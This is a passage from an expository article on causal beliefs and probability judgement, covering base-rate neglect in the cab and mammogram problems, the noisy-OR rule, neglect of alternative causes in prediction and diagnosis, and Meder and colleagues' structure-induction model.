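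Tversky and Kahneman argue that the correct answer is 41% in both versions. Before the witness speaks, the probability that a Blue cab was involved is 15%, whether because there are few Blue cabs or because Blue cabs have few accidents. The first version requires the assumption that both companies' cabs are equally safe, but uncertainty about this can hardly justify an answer of 80%. That answer would be correct only if each Blue cab were 5.7 times as likely to have an accident as each Green one, which would make a Blue cab and a Green cab equally likely to have been involved before the witness speaks. An answer of 60% implies a starting probability of about 27%, so people gave the causal base rate some weight, but too little.

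### A witness who expects Green cabs

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum argued in 1983 that the standard solution overlooks how witnesses make decisions. A witness who sees a cab at night has an impression between clearly Green and clearly Blue, and says "Blue" if the impression passes some threshold. In a city where most cabs are Green, a sensible witness will require a stronger impression before saying "Blue". The accuracy a court measures with equal numbers of each colour may therefore not apply on the street.

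We can calculate the size of the effect if we assume that impressions of the two colours follow bell curves with the same spread. A witness who is right about 80% of cabs of each colour has a threshold for saying "Blue" halfway between the two curves. To make as few mistakes as possible in a city where 85% of cabs are Green, the witness should raise that threshold until they call only 43% of Blue cabs and 3% of Green cabs "Blue". In 1,000 accidents, the witness would then say "Blue" for about 64 Blue cabs and 26 Green ones, and would be correct in 71% of those reports.

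This reasoning does not apply to the version about accidents. The fleets are equal in size, so a witness sees as many Blue cabs as Green ones and has no reason to raise the threshold, unless the witness knows the companies' accident records. The correct answer remains 41%. On Birnbaum's view of the witness, the correct answers to the two versions can therefore differ, and in the same direction as people's median answers do.

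The objection weakens Tversky and Kahneman's comparison but does not remove the evidence of base-rate neglect. In the problem, the court reproduced the conditions of the night, so a reader may fairly take the 80% at face value. Probably few people arrived at their answer by thinking about the witness's threshold. People also neglect base rates in problems without a witness, such as Casscells's question about a medical test.

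A more basic doubt is whether the difference between the versions is reliable. Sloman (2003), in *Causal Models can be Used to Predict Base-Rate Neglect*, gave one version or the other to 337 people recruited online. The median answer was 75% in both. The averages were 60% for the version about accidents and 58% for the version about fleet sizes, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Sloman also asked participants whether a change in the percentage of Blue cabs, or in the accuracy of the witness, would change their belief about the cab. Among those who answered the cab problem first, people who considered only the witness relevant gave a median of 80% in both versions, while people who considered both the witness and the base rate relevant gave medians of 50% and 46%. Sloman takes the answers about relevance to show each person's causal model. But a person could say that the percentage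 of Blue cabs would change their belief because it is evidence, without seeing it as a cause, and Sloman acknowledges that the study had no check against this. The results show that people who think a base rate is relevant tend to use it, which almost any theory would predict.

People may also have a legal reason to disregard the number of cabs. Sloman describes a 1992 experiment in which Gary Wells told students and experienced judges what proportion of the buses passing the scene of an accident belonged to a certain company. The participants used the proportion to estimate how likely the company's bus was to have been involved, but considered it irrelevant to a verdict against the company. Someone who treats the cab problem as a question about blame might ignore the size of the fleets for the same reason.

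### Evidence about the particular case

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, Bar-Hillel (1977) proposed that people rank information by how relevant it seems. They base their answer on whichever piece seems more relevant, and combine two pieces only if they seem about equally relevant. Information seems more relevant if it is specific to the case or causally connected to the outcome. The witness's report, for example, is about the cab in the accident, while the fleet sizes are about cabs in general.

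Bar-Hillel tested this account with a large set of problems, which she gave mainly to applicants to the Hebrew University during their entrance exams. In one, she replaced the witness with a pedestrian who didn't see the cab's colour but heard an intercom through its window. Of the smaller company's cabs, 80% have intercoms, compared with 20% of the larger company's. The numbers are the same as in the original problem, so the correct answer is still 41%. The median answer was 48%, much lower than the usual 80%, even though the base rate was still only each company's share of the cabs.

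Another problem contained no specific evidence. It stated that 80% of young adults were married and 20% single, and that the percentage who died by suicide was three times as high among single people. Participants estimated how many of 100 young adults who died by suicide were single. The correct answer is 43, because the odds are 0.2/0.8 × 3, or 3 to 4. The median answer was 75, which would be correct if half of young adults were single. Both statistics describe whole populations, so specificity cannot explain why participants used one and neglected the other. Bar-Hillel's explanation is that a higher suicide rate suggests that something about being single leads to suicide, while the number of single people does not.

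A third problem made the base rate more relevant. Two nearly identical motors run a pumping station, and one of them has caused 85% of past breakdowns. After a new breakdown, a testing device that is right four times out of five identifies the other motor as the cause. Participants could readily infer from the past breakdowns that the motor responsible for most of them was in worse condition.

| Problem | Base rate | Other information | Median answer | Correct answer |
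|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cab and witness | Number of cabs | Witness's report | 80% | 41% |
| Suicide | Number of single people | Suicide rates | 75% | 43% |
| Intercom | Number of cabs | Sound of an intercom | 48% | 41% |
| Motor | Past breakdowns | Testing device | 40% | 41% |

The intercom problem shows that a base rate can influence people even without a causal interpretation if the competing evidence is weak or unspecific. Tversky and Kahneman accept this and conclude that people use a base rate either when they can interpret it causally or when the other evidence is no more specific than the base rate.

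A median close to the correct answer doesn't mean that people reasoned correctly. Only 35 people answered the intercom problem and 39 the motor problem, and their answers were widely scattered. The most common answer to the motor problem was 15%, which people would reach by ignoring the testing device. Bar-Hillel inferred how relevant each statistic was from the features of the problem and never asked participants how relevant they found it. Her account therefore explains the results but gives no independent way to predict which statistic people will rely on in a new problem.

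In one case from Bar-Hillel's work, people saw a cause where there was none. Participants read that 80% of adults remember dreaming and 20% don't, and that in close to 70% of couples, either both spouses remember dreaming or neither does. They then judged how likely it was that the husband of a woman who doesn't remember dreaming doesn't either. The median answer was 70%. But if people married without regard to dreams, both spouses would remember dreaming in 64% of couples and neither would in 4%, so 68% of couples would match. The 70% figure therefore shows almost no tendency for like to marry like, and the correct answer is about 20%. Participants seem to have read such a tendency into the figure and relied on it instead of the base rate.

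### Giving false positives a cause

Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum, psychologists at MIT, proposed a more detailed theory of how causal beliefs affect the use of statistics. Krynski's doctoral thesis, *The Role of Temporal Factors and Prior Knowledge in Causal Learning* (2006), attributes base-rate neglect to a mismatch between the statistics people receive and the causal models they build. *When does information about causal structure improve statistical reasoning?* (McNair and Feeney, 2014) describes the proposed process in three steps: people form a model of what causes what, assign the available numbers to its parts, and calculate the answer from the model. They do not know how to use a number that has no place in the model.

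In Eddy's mammogram problem, cancer explains why some women have a positive result, but nothing explains why healthy women do. The false-positive rate therefore has no obvious place in a causal model of the problem. Krynski and Tenenbaum suggested that many people subtract it from the true-positive rate. The same method would produce the popular answer of 95% to Casscells's question if readers assume that the test detects every case and subtract the 5% false-positive rate from 100%.

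To remedy this, Krynski and Tenenbaum wrote two versions of the problem, one of which gives a cause for false positives. Both keep Eddy's figures of 1% for breast cancer and 80% for a positive mammogram given cancer. In the standard version, 15% of women without cancer also have a positive result. In the causal version, 30% of women have a benign cyst, 50% of women with a cyst have a positive result, and women with neither cancer nor a cyst have a negative result.

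Out of 1,000 women, 8 have a positive result because of cancer and 150 because of a cyst, so the probability of cancer given a positive result is 8 out of 158, or 5%. The standard version gives the same answer to the nearest whole per cent. Adding 8 and 150 counts twice any woman who has both cancer and a cyst, but this makes little difference when only 1% have cancer. If 20% had cancer, the sum would give 52% and the standard calculation 57%.

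About 45% of participants solved the causal version, compared with about 15% for the standard one. In an earlier experiment with a simpler problem, the shares were about 45% and 25%. In both experiments, fewer than 10% of those who learned about cysts neglected the base rate, compared with about 30% of the rest. Krynski and Tenenbaum explained the false positives and left the base rate of cancer alone, whereas Ajzen gave people a reason to see the base rate itself as the result of a cause.

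Later experiments found much smaller benefits. McNair and Feeney gave the same two versions of the mammogram problem to students and others at Queen's University Belfast. Very few people solved either version, and the success rates did not differ significantly. On three other problems, causal explanations raised the share of correct answers, but only from about 10% to 22%. It made little difference whether participants read separate figures for cysts or were just told that cysts caused the false positives. The benefit therefore seems to come from mentioning a cause, not from the statistics given with it.

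Hayes, Newell and Hawkins (2013), in *Causal model and sampling approaches to reducing base rate neglect*, found that explaining the false positives reduced the share of answers that were 65% or higher from 44% to 24%. But when participants had to supply their own number, the explanation did not increase the share of correct answers, which was 12% overall. It did help them pick the correct answer from a list of four. Because the list included 5%, 65% and 80%, participants could choose correctly just by sensing that the probability was low, so people may improve on this task without being able to do the calculation.

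The weaker results may be partly because Krynski and Tenenbaum's participants were MIT students. McNair and Feeney (2015), in *Whose statistical reasoning is facilitated by a causal structure intervention?*, tested this idea by measuring how well psychology students in Belfast handled basic numerical problems. In the first experiment, 13 of 71 students solved the causal version and 5 of 73 solved the standard one. In the second, 17% and 11% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In both experiments, the causal version significantly improved performance only among the more numerate students. Knowing where the false positives come from does not teach people how to combine the numbers, so it may help only those who already can.

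In *Causal explanation improves judgment under uncertainty, but rarely in a Bayesian way*, Hayes, Ngo and colleagues (2018) also found that causal explanations made some errors smaller without making correct solutions more frequent. When they traced how people reached their answers, they found a mixture of strategies, including paying more attention to the statistic that had an explanation. This is hard to reconcile with the last step of Krynski and Tenenbaum's theory, in which people who have a suitable causal model then apply Bayes' rule correctly.

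### Separating causes from strength of evidence

Konuk, Navarre and Mascarenhas (2024), in *Effects of causal structure and evidential impact on probabilistic reasoning*, point out that the cyst version of the problem changes the causal story and also introduces a hypothesis that a positive mammogram strongly supports. With Krynski and Tenenbaum's figures, a positive result raises the probability of a cyst from 30% to about 95%, but lowers the probability that a woman is free of cancer from 99% to 95%. People may judge a hypothesis by its evidential impact, meaning how much the evidence raises its probability, instead of by its final probability. They would then be drawn to the cyst explanation even if they gave no thought to causes.

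Konuk and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two influences. Participants read a story about an ancient village that chooses 100 men for a parade and then selects 50 of them as leaders. The leaders always consist of 30 young men and 20 older men, so a leader picked at random has a 60% chance of being young. Only the route to this result varies:

| | Young men in the parade | Older men in the parade | Young men who become leaders | Older men who become leaders |
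|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second selection favours the young | 40 | 60 | 30 (75%) | 20 (33%) |
| Second selection favours the old | 70 | 30 | 30 (43%) | 20 (67%) |

The first selection supplies the base rate, and the fact that a man became a leader is the evidence about him. Konuk and colleagues also varied whether age had a causal role at each stage. In the first selection, a priestess either favoured one age group or left the choice to a blindfolded child who drew names. In the second, the men either threw darts at a bull, at which one age group was better, or planted staffs in the ground and waited to see which the bull trampled.

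The 352 participants included in the analysis judged the probability that one of the leaders was young. They gave higher probabilities when the second selection favoured young men than when the first did, although the correct answer was 60% in both cases. They therefore gave the evidence more weight than the base rate, even though a diagram let them count the young and older leaders directly.

Making age a cause in the first selection had only a small effect on the answers and did not make them significantly more accurate. Making age a cause in the second selection had a larger effect and made the answers less accurate, because participants gave still more weight to evidence they were already overweighting. Konuk and colleagues also asked participants to recall the numbers in the story. The answers matched participants' memory of each group's success in the second selection more closely than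 they matched the result of applying Bayes' rule to all the numbers participants remembered.

Krynski and Tenenbaum's theory predicts that people do best when both the base rate and the evidence have a causal explanation, but the experiment did not support this prediction. The results fit better with the simpler idea that people give a statistic more weight when they know a cause for it. In the exam and cab problems, the causal explanation was for a base rate that people would otherwise have neglected, so the extra weight made their answers more accurate. An expert who hears a causal explanation for a test result, but not for the base rate, may become less accurate.

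## Do people really give causes more weight than effects when they judge probabilities?

Tversky and Kahneman's account implies that people's predictive judgements, from cause to effect, are too high compared with their diagnostic judgements, from effect to cause. To test this, an experimenter needs to know the correct probabilities. The two probabilities are equal in the eye-colour problem, but they differ for most causes and effects, and people show a bias only if their two answers differ by the wrong amount.

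### One cause among several

Suppose a severe storm hits a town in 20% of winters and has a 0.6 probability of being enough by itself to flood a particular cellar. Other causes, such as a burst pipe or a blocked drain, together have a 0.3 probability of flooding it in any winter. How probable is a flood in a winter with a severe storm?

The cellar stays dry only if the storm fails to flood it and everything else fails too. The probability of that is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so the probability of a flood is 72%. In general, let c be the named cause and e the effect. Let w be the probability that c produces e by itself, and a the probability that something else does. Then

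P(e|c) = 1 − (1 − w)(1 − a)

This is the noisy-OR rule. It assumes that the causes act independently, that each can only make the effect more likely, and that the other causes are equally common with and without c. Someone who forgets about pipes and drains will answer 60%, which is w.

For the diagnostic question, suppose 200 of 1,000 winters have a severe storm. The cellar floods in 144 of those 200 winters and in 240 of the other 800, so a storm occurred in 144 of the 384 winters with a flood, or 37.5%. Someone who forgets the other causes of flooding will answer 100%, because a storm would then be the only possible explanation. Forgetting other causes makes predictions too low and diagnoses too high, the opposite of what Tversky and Kahneman's account implies.

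In this example, the correct predictive answer is almost twice the correct diagnostic one. P(e|c) is higher than P(c|e) whenever the effect is more common than the cause, as often happens when an effect has several causes. People who give higher numbers for predictions than for diagnoses may therefore be right.

### Forgetting other causes

Fernbach and Darlow (2009), in *Causal Asymmetry in Inductive Judgments*, used the noisy-OR rule to compare people's answers with what those people's own beliefs implied. They wrote 40 items in which a property can pass from one thing to another, such as from a mother to her newborn baby. The property had strong alternative causes in half of the items and weak ones in the rest. For example, a baby can inherit dark skin from its father, but a drug-addicted baby almost certainly has a drug-addicted mother.

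Each of the 180 participants answered one question about every item. Depending on the item, they estimated how common the cause was, how likely it was to produce the effect, how likely the effect was without it, or one of the two conditional probabilities. Fernbach and Darlow put the first three estimates into the rule and calculated what the conditional probabilities should be.

The diagnostic judgements and the calculated values both averaged 70%. The judgements were also lower for properties with strong alternative causes, as they should be. The predictive judgements averaged 72%, while the calculated values averaged 81%. People's estimates of w were the best predictor of their predictive judgements, and the full rule added no predictive value.

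This comparison tests whether people's judgements are consistent, not whether their beliefs about babies are true. It also depends on their estimates of how likely the effect is without the cause. If those estimates were too high, the calculated predictions would be too high and the calculated diagnoses too low, but the calculated diagnoses closely matched people's answers.

Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman (2010) ran a more direct test in *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning*. They told some participants that no other causes were present. In the cellar example, this should lower the prediction from 72% to 60% and raise the diagnosis from 37.5% to 100%. People who had already overlooked the other causes would not change their answer.

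Their first study involved 265 mental-health practitioners, most of them medical doctors, attending a course on psychiatric drugs. One group judged how likely a patient with depression was to be lethargic, and the other judged how likely a lethargic patient was to have depression. Each group answered the ordinary question on the first day and the version without other causes the next day. The second study asked 75 Brown University students about actions and the goals they serve, and the third asked 63 Brown students about properties that pass from one thing to another. In these two studies, different students answered the two versions.

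| Average judgement | Prediction, other causes possible | Prediction, no other causes | Diagnosis, other causes possible | Diagnosis, no other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioners (scale of 1 to 10) | 6.9 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| Students, goals (0 to 100) | 59 | 59 | 55 | 83 |
| Students, transmission (0 to 100) | 75 | 76 | 69 | 94 |

Ruling out other causes raised diagnostic judgements in all three studies but made no detectable difference to predictions. In the two student studies, the strength of the other causes also affected diagnoses but not predictions.

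The practitioners' diagnostic answers changed in the right direction, but not by much. If nothing else could have made the patient lethargic, depression would be certain, yet their average rating was only 6.7 out of 10. They may have doubted that anyone could rule out every other cause of lethargy. The study also used a single case, and its scale ran from "least likely" to "most likely", so the ratings are not probabilities.

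Participants may also have understood the predictive question differently from how it was intended. A practitioner who is asked how likely a depressed patient is to be lethargic might instead answer how likely depression is to make the patient lethargic, and other causes of lethargy are irrelevant to that question. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman chose their wording to avoid this and thought it unlikely, but accepted that they could not rule it out. This interpretation is the causal reading of a conditional probability, so it could explain the low predictions without making them an artefact of the wording.

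The error can have practical consequences. A doctor who considers only an elderly patient's heart failure when predicting whether they will survive for five years will be too optimistic, because the patient could die of something else. When the effect is good, ignoring other causes makes people too pessimistic. For example, a graduate student who judges their job prospects only by their current research will leave out the work they have yet to do.

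People who neglect other causes can even treat evidence for an outcome as evidence against it. *Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference* (Fernbach and Rehder, 2013) describes an experiment about the 2010 elections to the US House of Representatives. Some participants learned that a newspaper had endorsed one Republican candidate, which is weak evidence that the Republicans would win the House. They were less willing to bet on a Republican victory than participants given no evidence. Suppose everything else gives the party a 60% chance, and the endorsement has a 5% chance of being enough by itself. The chance of a win is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.40 = 62%, but someone who considers only the endorsement will give a much lower figure.

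### Other causes in plain view

People might leave out other causes because they don't think of them. Fernbach and Rehder tested this with invented categories, so that participants knew only what the experimenters taught them. In one category, a type of star called a Myastar, high density caused a star to have many planets. Participants learned how strong this cause was and how often the effect occurred without it, and they had a diagram of the causes in front of them while they answered.

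In the first experiment, with 96 students at New York University, the named cause produced each of two effects with probability 40% for half of the participants and 80% for the rest. All other causes together produced one effect with probability 25% and the other with probability 75%. When the 40% cause was present, the correct probabilities of the effects were therefore 55% and 85%, but participants gave both effects almost the same rating. They had understood the information, because they rated the effect with stronger alternatives higher when the named cause was absent and judged it more common overall.

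Participants probably didn't ignore the other causes completely, because their ratings were too high for that. When the named cause had a strength of 40%, their average prediction was 13.4 on a slider from 0 to 20. If we treat the slider as a probability scale, that is 67%, far above the 40% they would have given if they had considered only the named cause. The experiment shows that people failed to distinguish weak alternative causes from strong ones, but it gives no clear evidence that their predictions were too low.

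The other two experiments showed limits to the accuracy of diagnosis. In the second, some participants learned about a single named alternative, such as the star's high temperature, but did not learn whether a particular star had it. Allowing for such an alternative means multiplying its strength by the probability that it is present, so an alternative with a strength of 75% that occurs in two-thirds of stars contributes 50%. These participants' predictions and diagnoses did not vary with the strength of the alternative.

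When participants in the third experiment knew that the alternative cause was present, they took its strength into account in both directions, although the effect on predictions was small (18.3 for a strong alternative and 17.2 for a weak one, on the same slider). When the experimenters said explicitly that nobody knew whether it was present, its strength again made no difference in either direction. Uncertainty about other causes therefore seems to be an important part of the difficulty.

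Fernbach and Rehder suggest that people may take more care over other causes when they diagnose than when they predict because they have learned from experience which omission leads to the larger error. Leaving out other causes can lower a prediction only from its correct value to w, which is a small error if the named cause is strong. In a diagnosis, it always leads to an answer of 100%. In a theoretical model that Icard and Goodman published in 2015, cited in *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021), neglecting other causes loses too little information on average to make considering them worthwhile. But people do not seem to weigh the possible error case by case, since in the Myastar experiment they were equally insensitive to alternatives when the named cause was weak and the possible error was large.

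### Can both accounts be right?

Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman concluded that their results contradict Tversky and Kahneman's claim about predictions and diagnoses. They objected that the claim rested on a single question, although the problem about the heights of fathers and sons gave a similar result. Bes, Sloman and colleagues (2012) report in *Non-Bayesian Inference* that Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman later tried to reproduce the original effect and failed.

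They also reinterpreted a finding by Medin and colleagues, who had argued in 2003 that people find it easier to reason from causes to effects. Lions can pick up a property by eating hyenas, and people think it more likely that lions have a property if hyenas have it than that hyenas have it if lions do. But lions eat many other animals, so a property found in lions may well have come from elsewhere. People who allow for this should give a lower probability when they reason diagnostically, from lions to hyenas.

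The eye-colour answers are harder to explain this way. In the earlier figures, 300 of 1,000 mothers have blue eyes, and 180 of those have blue-eyed daughters. Of the 700 mothers without blue eyes, 120 have blue-eyed daughters, so a is 17%. The correct answer is 60% in both directions, and the noisy-OR rule gives that figure when w is 52%. Someone who forgot the father when predicting but remembered him when diagnosing would answer 52% for the daughter and 60% for the mother. They would therefore favour the inference from daughter to mother, which only 21 of the 165 respondents did.

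The same calculation counts against the suggestion in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* that people favour the inference from mother to daughter because they forget the father. The suggestion could still be right if people who think of the father lower their diagnostic judgement too far.

The difference in tasks may explain part of the conflict. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to compare the two directions, while Fernbach and his colleagues collected a separate probability estimate for each. People comparing two inferences may choose the one that feels easier, and Fernbach (2010), in *Causal Models in Prediction and Diagnosis*, reports that diagnosis is slower and more difficult than prediction. A person could find the prediction easier and still give it a lower probability. This conjecture would explain why people can prefer the causal direction in a comparison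 and underestimate it in a numerical judgement.

In both accounts, people concentrate on what the named cause does. An answer of w is close to a pure causal reading, because it states only how strongly the cause produces the effect. It is lower even than the intervention probability, which also counts other causes. If someone created a storm, the pipes might still burst and the drains might still block, so the probability of a flood would be 72%. A person can therefore read a conditional probability causally and give an answer that is too low.

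### The same statistics with different causal stories

The best evidence for Tversky and Kahneman's view comes from experiments by Bes and colleagues, who kept the statistics the same and changed only the causal story. In the first experiment, 144 students in Toulouse read about sets of three related variables, such as sleep quality, magnesium level and muscle tone. All three were high in 40% of people, all three were low in another 40%, and the remaining 20% had some high and some low.

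Participants then read a scientific explanation of the relationship. In one version, good sleep raises magnesium, which improves muscle tone. In another, the chain runs from muscle tone to sleep. In a third, magnesium is a common cause of both. Control questions included no explanation. Participants judged how likely a woman who sleeps well is to have good muscle tone.

The correct answer is the same in every version. Half of all people sleep well, and about 43% both sleep well and have good muscle tone, so the probability is 0.433 / 0.5, or 87%. Good sleep and good muscle tone are equally common, so the predictive and diagnostic probabilities are equal, as in the eye-colour problem.

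Participants gave higher probabilities for predictive chains than for diagnostic ones, and the lowest probabilities for common causes. A second experiment with 180 students repeated these results. The students also gave higher probabilities when one variable directly caused the other than when a third variable came between them. In a third experiment, 120 students saw individual cases on a screen instead of reading percentages. The pattern was the same, whether they saw 5 cases or 60.

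The effect of direction was small, and only a minority of participants clearly showed it. The difference between predictive and diagnostic chains was about a fifth of a standard deviation in each of the first two experiments. The figure printed for the third is more than ten times as large and is probably an error. When Bes and colleagues grouped participants by their pattern of answers, only 20% in the first experiment clearly rated predictive chains above diagnostic ones, compared with 36% and 39% in the other two.

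Almost all the average answers were also far too low, at around 50% to 60%. Some participants may have reported the share of all people who had both features (43%) instead of the share among those who sleep well (87%). The experiments therefore support a relative bias towards prediction, but they provide no evidence that people's predictions were too high in absolute terms.

The low answers for common causes are more surprising. Participants gave lower probabilities for the common cause than for either chain, but Bes and colleagues proved that the correct answer must lie between the answers for the two chains, or equal them, if every causal link is equally strong and every first cause is equally common. An inference through a common cause takes one step backward and one step forward, so it combines features of both chains. Suppose that each effect occurs with probability 0.8 if its cause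 is present and 0.2 if the cause is absent, and that the first cause is present in 20% of cases. The probability is then 68% for the predictive chain, 50% for the common cause and 35% for the diagnostic chain.

A causal reading could explain this. If magnesium causes both good sleep and good muscle tone, then sleep has no effect on muscle tone, and intervening on sleep would leave the probability of good muscle tone at its base rate of 50%. In the first experiment, participants who had no causal explanation gave an average of 52%, and the average for common causes was even lower. On average, then, participants treated good sleep as almost no evidence about muscle tone. This interpretation is tentative because answers were generally low, and confusion about the percentages would also have lowered the average.

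### What the question asks

Small changes in wording can make prediction and diagnosis appear asymmetric. Shou and Smithson (2015), in *Effects of question formats on causal judgments and model evaluation*, gave people the results of a fictitious laboratory test. A gene changed state in 12 of 16 DNA strands exposed to a protein and in 4 of 16 unexposed strands. In one study, 100 people recruited online answered either a predictive or a diagnostic question about a new sample. The diagnostic answers were somewhat higher and varied less from person to person.

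The two questions had different correct answers, so this result may only appear to reverse Tversky and Kahneman's asymmetry. The predictive question was how likely the protein was to change a gene that had not yet changed. The correct answer is w, which is 67% under the noisy-OR rule when a is 25% and P(e|c) is 75%. In the diagnostic question, the sample had been exposed and had changed, and participants judged how likely the change was to be "due to" the protein.

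That probability is between 67% and 89%, depending on whether one credits the protein when something else would also have changed the gene. Higher diagnostic answers are therefore reasonable. The question also differs from P(c|e), because it is about whether the cause was responsible, given that it was present.

In another study, Shou and Smithson left out the statement that the sample had been exposed to the protein. Answers became lower and more varied, and people who thought exposure more likely gave higher answers. This too is sensible, since the protein could have changed the gene only if the sample had been exposed to it. The results show how easily people read a diagnostic question as one about responsibility, and that they fill in missing details in different ways.

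In an earlier study, the same researchers asked 73 American adults several questions about similar data. Participants gave wider ranges of uncertainty for predictions than for judgements of whether the protein was responsible or how strong the relationship was. But the predictive question was also the only one about future cases and the only one that asked for a number out of 100 strands, so the extra uncertainty may have come from the question's form rather than the direction of reasoning.

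### Events in backward order

People have more trouble even recording a conditional probability correctly when it goes from a later event to an earlier one. Gugga and Corter gave quiz problems to 123 students on introductory statistics courses at a graduate school of education in *Effects of Temporal and Causal Schemas on Probability Problem Solving* (2014). The students had recently covered conditional probability and could use their notes.

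One problem was about a friend travelling by bus. In the forward version, 60% of buses are local, and the friend has a 90% chance of arriving on time on an express bus and a 65% chance on a local one. Students had to find the probability that the friend arrives on time. In the backward version, the friend arrives late 60% of the time, and has caught an express bus for 90% of on-time arrivals and 65% of late ones. Students had to find the probability that the friend had caught an express bus. The arithmetic is the same in both versions, and the answer is 75%.

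About 75% of students wrote the conditional probabilities correctly in the forward version, compared with 57% in the backward version. Of the 29 who made an error in the backward version, 15 swapped the two events and wrote the probability of arriving on time given an express bus. None of the 14 who made an error in the forward version swapped the events. Inverse confusion in this problem therefore always turned a backward probability into a forward one.

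The difference was larger in a second problem, about studying for an exam and passing it, where 66% of students wrote the conditional probability correctly in the forward (causal) direction and 36% did in the backward direction. But the backward version asked about a student who "did not" study, while the forward version asked about one who "fails", so the extra negative may have made it harder. The direction did not significantly change the share of students who reached the right final answer in either problem.

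An earlier study in *Schematic Effects on Probability Problem Solving* (Gugga, 2012) gave the opposite result for a bus problem. Among 59 online students, 86% wrote the conditional probabilities correctly when the question asked for a backward probability, but only 52% did when it asked for a forward one. Gugga noticed that each version supplied numbers in the opposite direction from the probability it asked for. The students seem to have struggled to translate the backward statements in the text, whichever probability they had to find. Gugga reached this explanation after seeing the results, but the later quiz, which used rewritten problems to test it, supported it.

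Gugga and Corter describe a 1986 study in which Ruma Falk found a similar difficulty. An urn contains two white and two black marbles, and someone draws two without replacing the first. Most people correctly said that if the first is white, the second is white with probability 1/3. When asked how probable it is that the first was white if the second is white, many replied that the question made no sense. Others ignored the second marble because they thought a later draw could not affect an earlier one. The correct answer is again 1/3, because the first marble must have been one of the other three, and only one of those is white. People who ignore the second marble confuse affecting an event with providing evidence about it.

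The difficulty seems to come from the order in which events happen rather than the order in which people learn about them. Shankar, Byrom and colleagues (2024), in *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect*, asked people to judge how well a medicine worked after seeing a series of patients. It made little difference whether participants saw the treatment or the outcome first. However, they were judging a causal effect, so the result may not apply to judgements of conditional probability.

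### How far the findings extend to experts

The most consistent finding is that people tend to neglect other causes when they predict an effect. Studies have found this with familiar and invented material, and with both doctors and students, although Fernbach took part in all of them. The tendency weakens when people know that another cause is present. The difference between predictive and diagnostic answers is much less consistent and changes with the strength of the other causes, the wording of the question and whether people compare the two directions. Bes and colleagues found a bias towards prediction when they removed the statistical reasons for a difference, but only a minority of participants clearly showed it.

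The mental-health practitioners, the only professionals in these experiments, were as insensitive to other causes as the students when they made predictions, so clinical training evidently did not prevent the error. But they judged one case and used a different scale from the students, so the results cannot show whether experts are generally better or worse. Greater responsibility may not help much either. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* cites experiments in which people kept their biases, sometimes in a slightly weaker form, even when experimenters made the rewards for good judgement many times larger.

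## Is the causal reading an error, or an answer to a different question?

In *Conditionals and the Hierarchy of Causal Queries*, Skovgaard-Olsen, Stephan and Waldmann (2021) note that people who neglect other causes when they predict an effect may be misjudging a probability, or they may be answering a different question, about how strongly the named cause produces the effect.

Tversky and Kahneman regard causal answers as biases because they depart from the laws of probability. Other psychologists argue that people reason well but are unsure what causes what, so their answers should differ from a simple count of the cases they have seen. It is also possible that the wording leads people to imagine someone making A happen, and that they give a sensible answer to that question. These accounts predict different results when an experimenter changes the question:

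| Account | The question says plainly that A was only observed | The question supplies complete statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Biased judgement | Misunderstandings disappear, but some causal influence remains | The bias remains |
| Uncertain causal model | No change | Answers match the statistics |
| Causal wording | Causal answers disappear | Causal answers remain |

### Why use the laws of probability as the standard?

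The usual argument, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti made in the 1920s and 1930s, is that anyone who accepts bets at odds that break the laws of probability can end up with a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

The probability of B given A corresponds to a bet on B that is called off if A does not occur. Suppose an insurer sells tickets on homes like Peter's in the burglar-alarm problem. A ticket pays £100 if burglars break in during the year, but the buyer gets a refund if the home has no alarm at the end of the year. In the earlier example, where 18 of 54 victims bought alarms, 118 homes had an alarm at the end of the year and burglars had broken into 20 of them, so a fair price is about £17. An insurer who reasons that an alarm cuts the risk to 2%, and so charges £2, will lose an average of about £15 on each ticket that isn't refunded.

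The argument shows that 2% is the wrong conditional probability, but not that the insurer is mistaken about alarms. An insurer who thought through the refund rule might realise that many owners buy an alarm after a burglary, and raise the price. To find out whether a causal answer comes from a mistaken belief or a misunderstood question, one has to see what the person answers once the question is clear.

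Even if clearer wording changed people's answers, that alone would not refute Tversky and Kahneman's anchoring account. They hold that a causal impression can influence even people who understand the question, so refuting the account would require wording that removes all causal influence.

### Reasoning from an uncertain causal model

In *Beyond the Information Given*, Waldmann, Hagmayer and Blaisdell (2006) argue that people must learn more than which events go together, because otherwise they could not distinguish a cause from a mere correlation, or an observation from an intervention. On this view, people infer a causal model from the cases they see and then use that model to answer questions. Krynski and Tenenbaum take the same view in their theory of base-rate neglect.

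Björn Meder, Ralf Mayrhofer and Michael Waldmann developed a mathematical version for diagnostic judgements in *Structure Induction in Diagnostic Causal Reasoning* (2014). They object to treating the observed P(cause|effect) as the correct answer, because a pattern in a small sample may be an accident. Their structure-induction model has four steps:

1. List the candidate causal structures. In the simplest case there are two: either the cause sometimes produces the effect, or the two are unrelated. If there is a link, the cause and any other causes combine by the noisy-OR rule.
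2. Give each structure a weight according to how well it predicts the data, using Bayes' rule. Because nobody knows how strong the causes are, this calculation averages over all possible strengths.
3. Work out the probability of the cause given the effect under each structure. If there is no link, the effect is no evidence about the cause, so the answer is just the cause's base rate.
4. Average the answers, using the weights from the second step:

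P(c|e) = P(link|data) × P(c|e, link) + P(no link|data) × P(c|e, no link)

Suppose a doctor has records on two new drugs, with 20 patients for each, and wants to know the probability that a new patient with a rash has taken the drug. The calculation below starts by treating a link and no link as equally probable, and all strengths of link as equally plausible.

| | Drug X | Drug Y |
|---|---|---|
| Rashes among 10 patients who took the drug | 3 | 9 |
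| Rashes among 10 patients who did not | 1 | 3 |
| Observed P(drug\|rash) | 75% | 75% |
| Weight of "no link" | 59% | 3% |
| P(drug\|rash) if there is no link | 50% | 50% |
| P(drug\|rash) if there is a link | 70% | 70% |
| Averaged answer | 58% | 69% |

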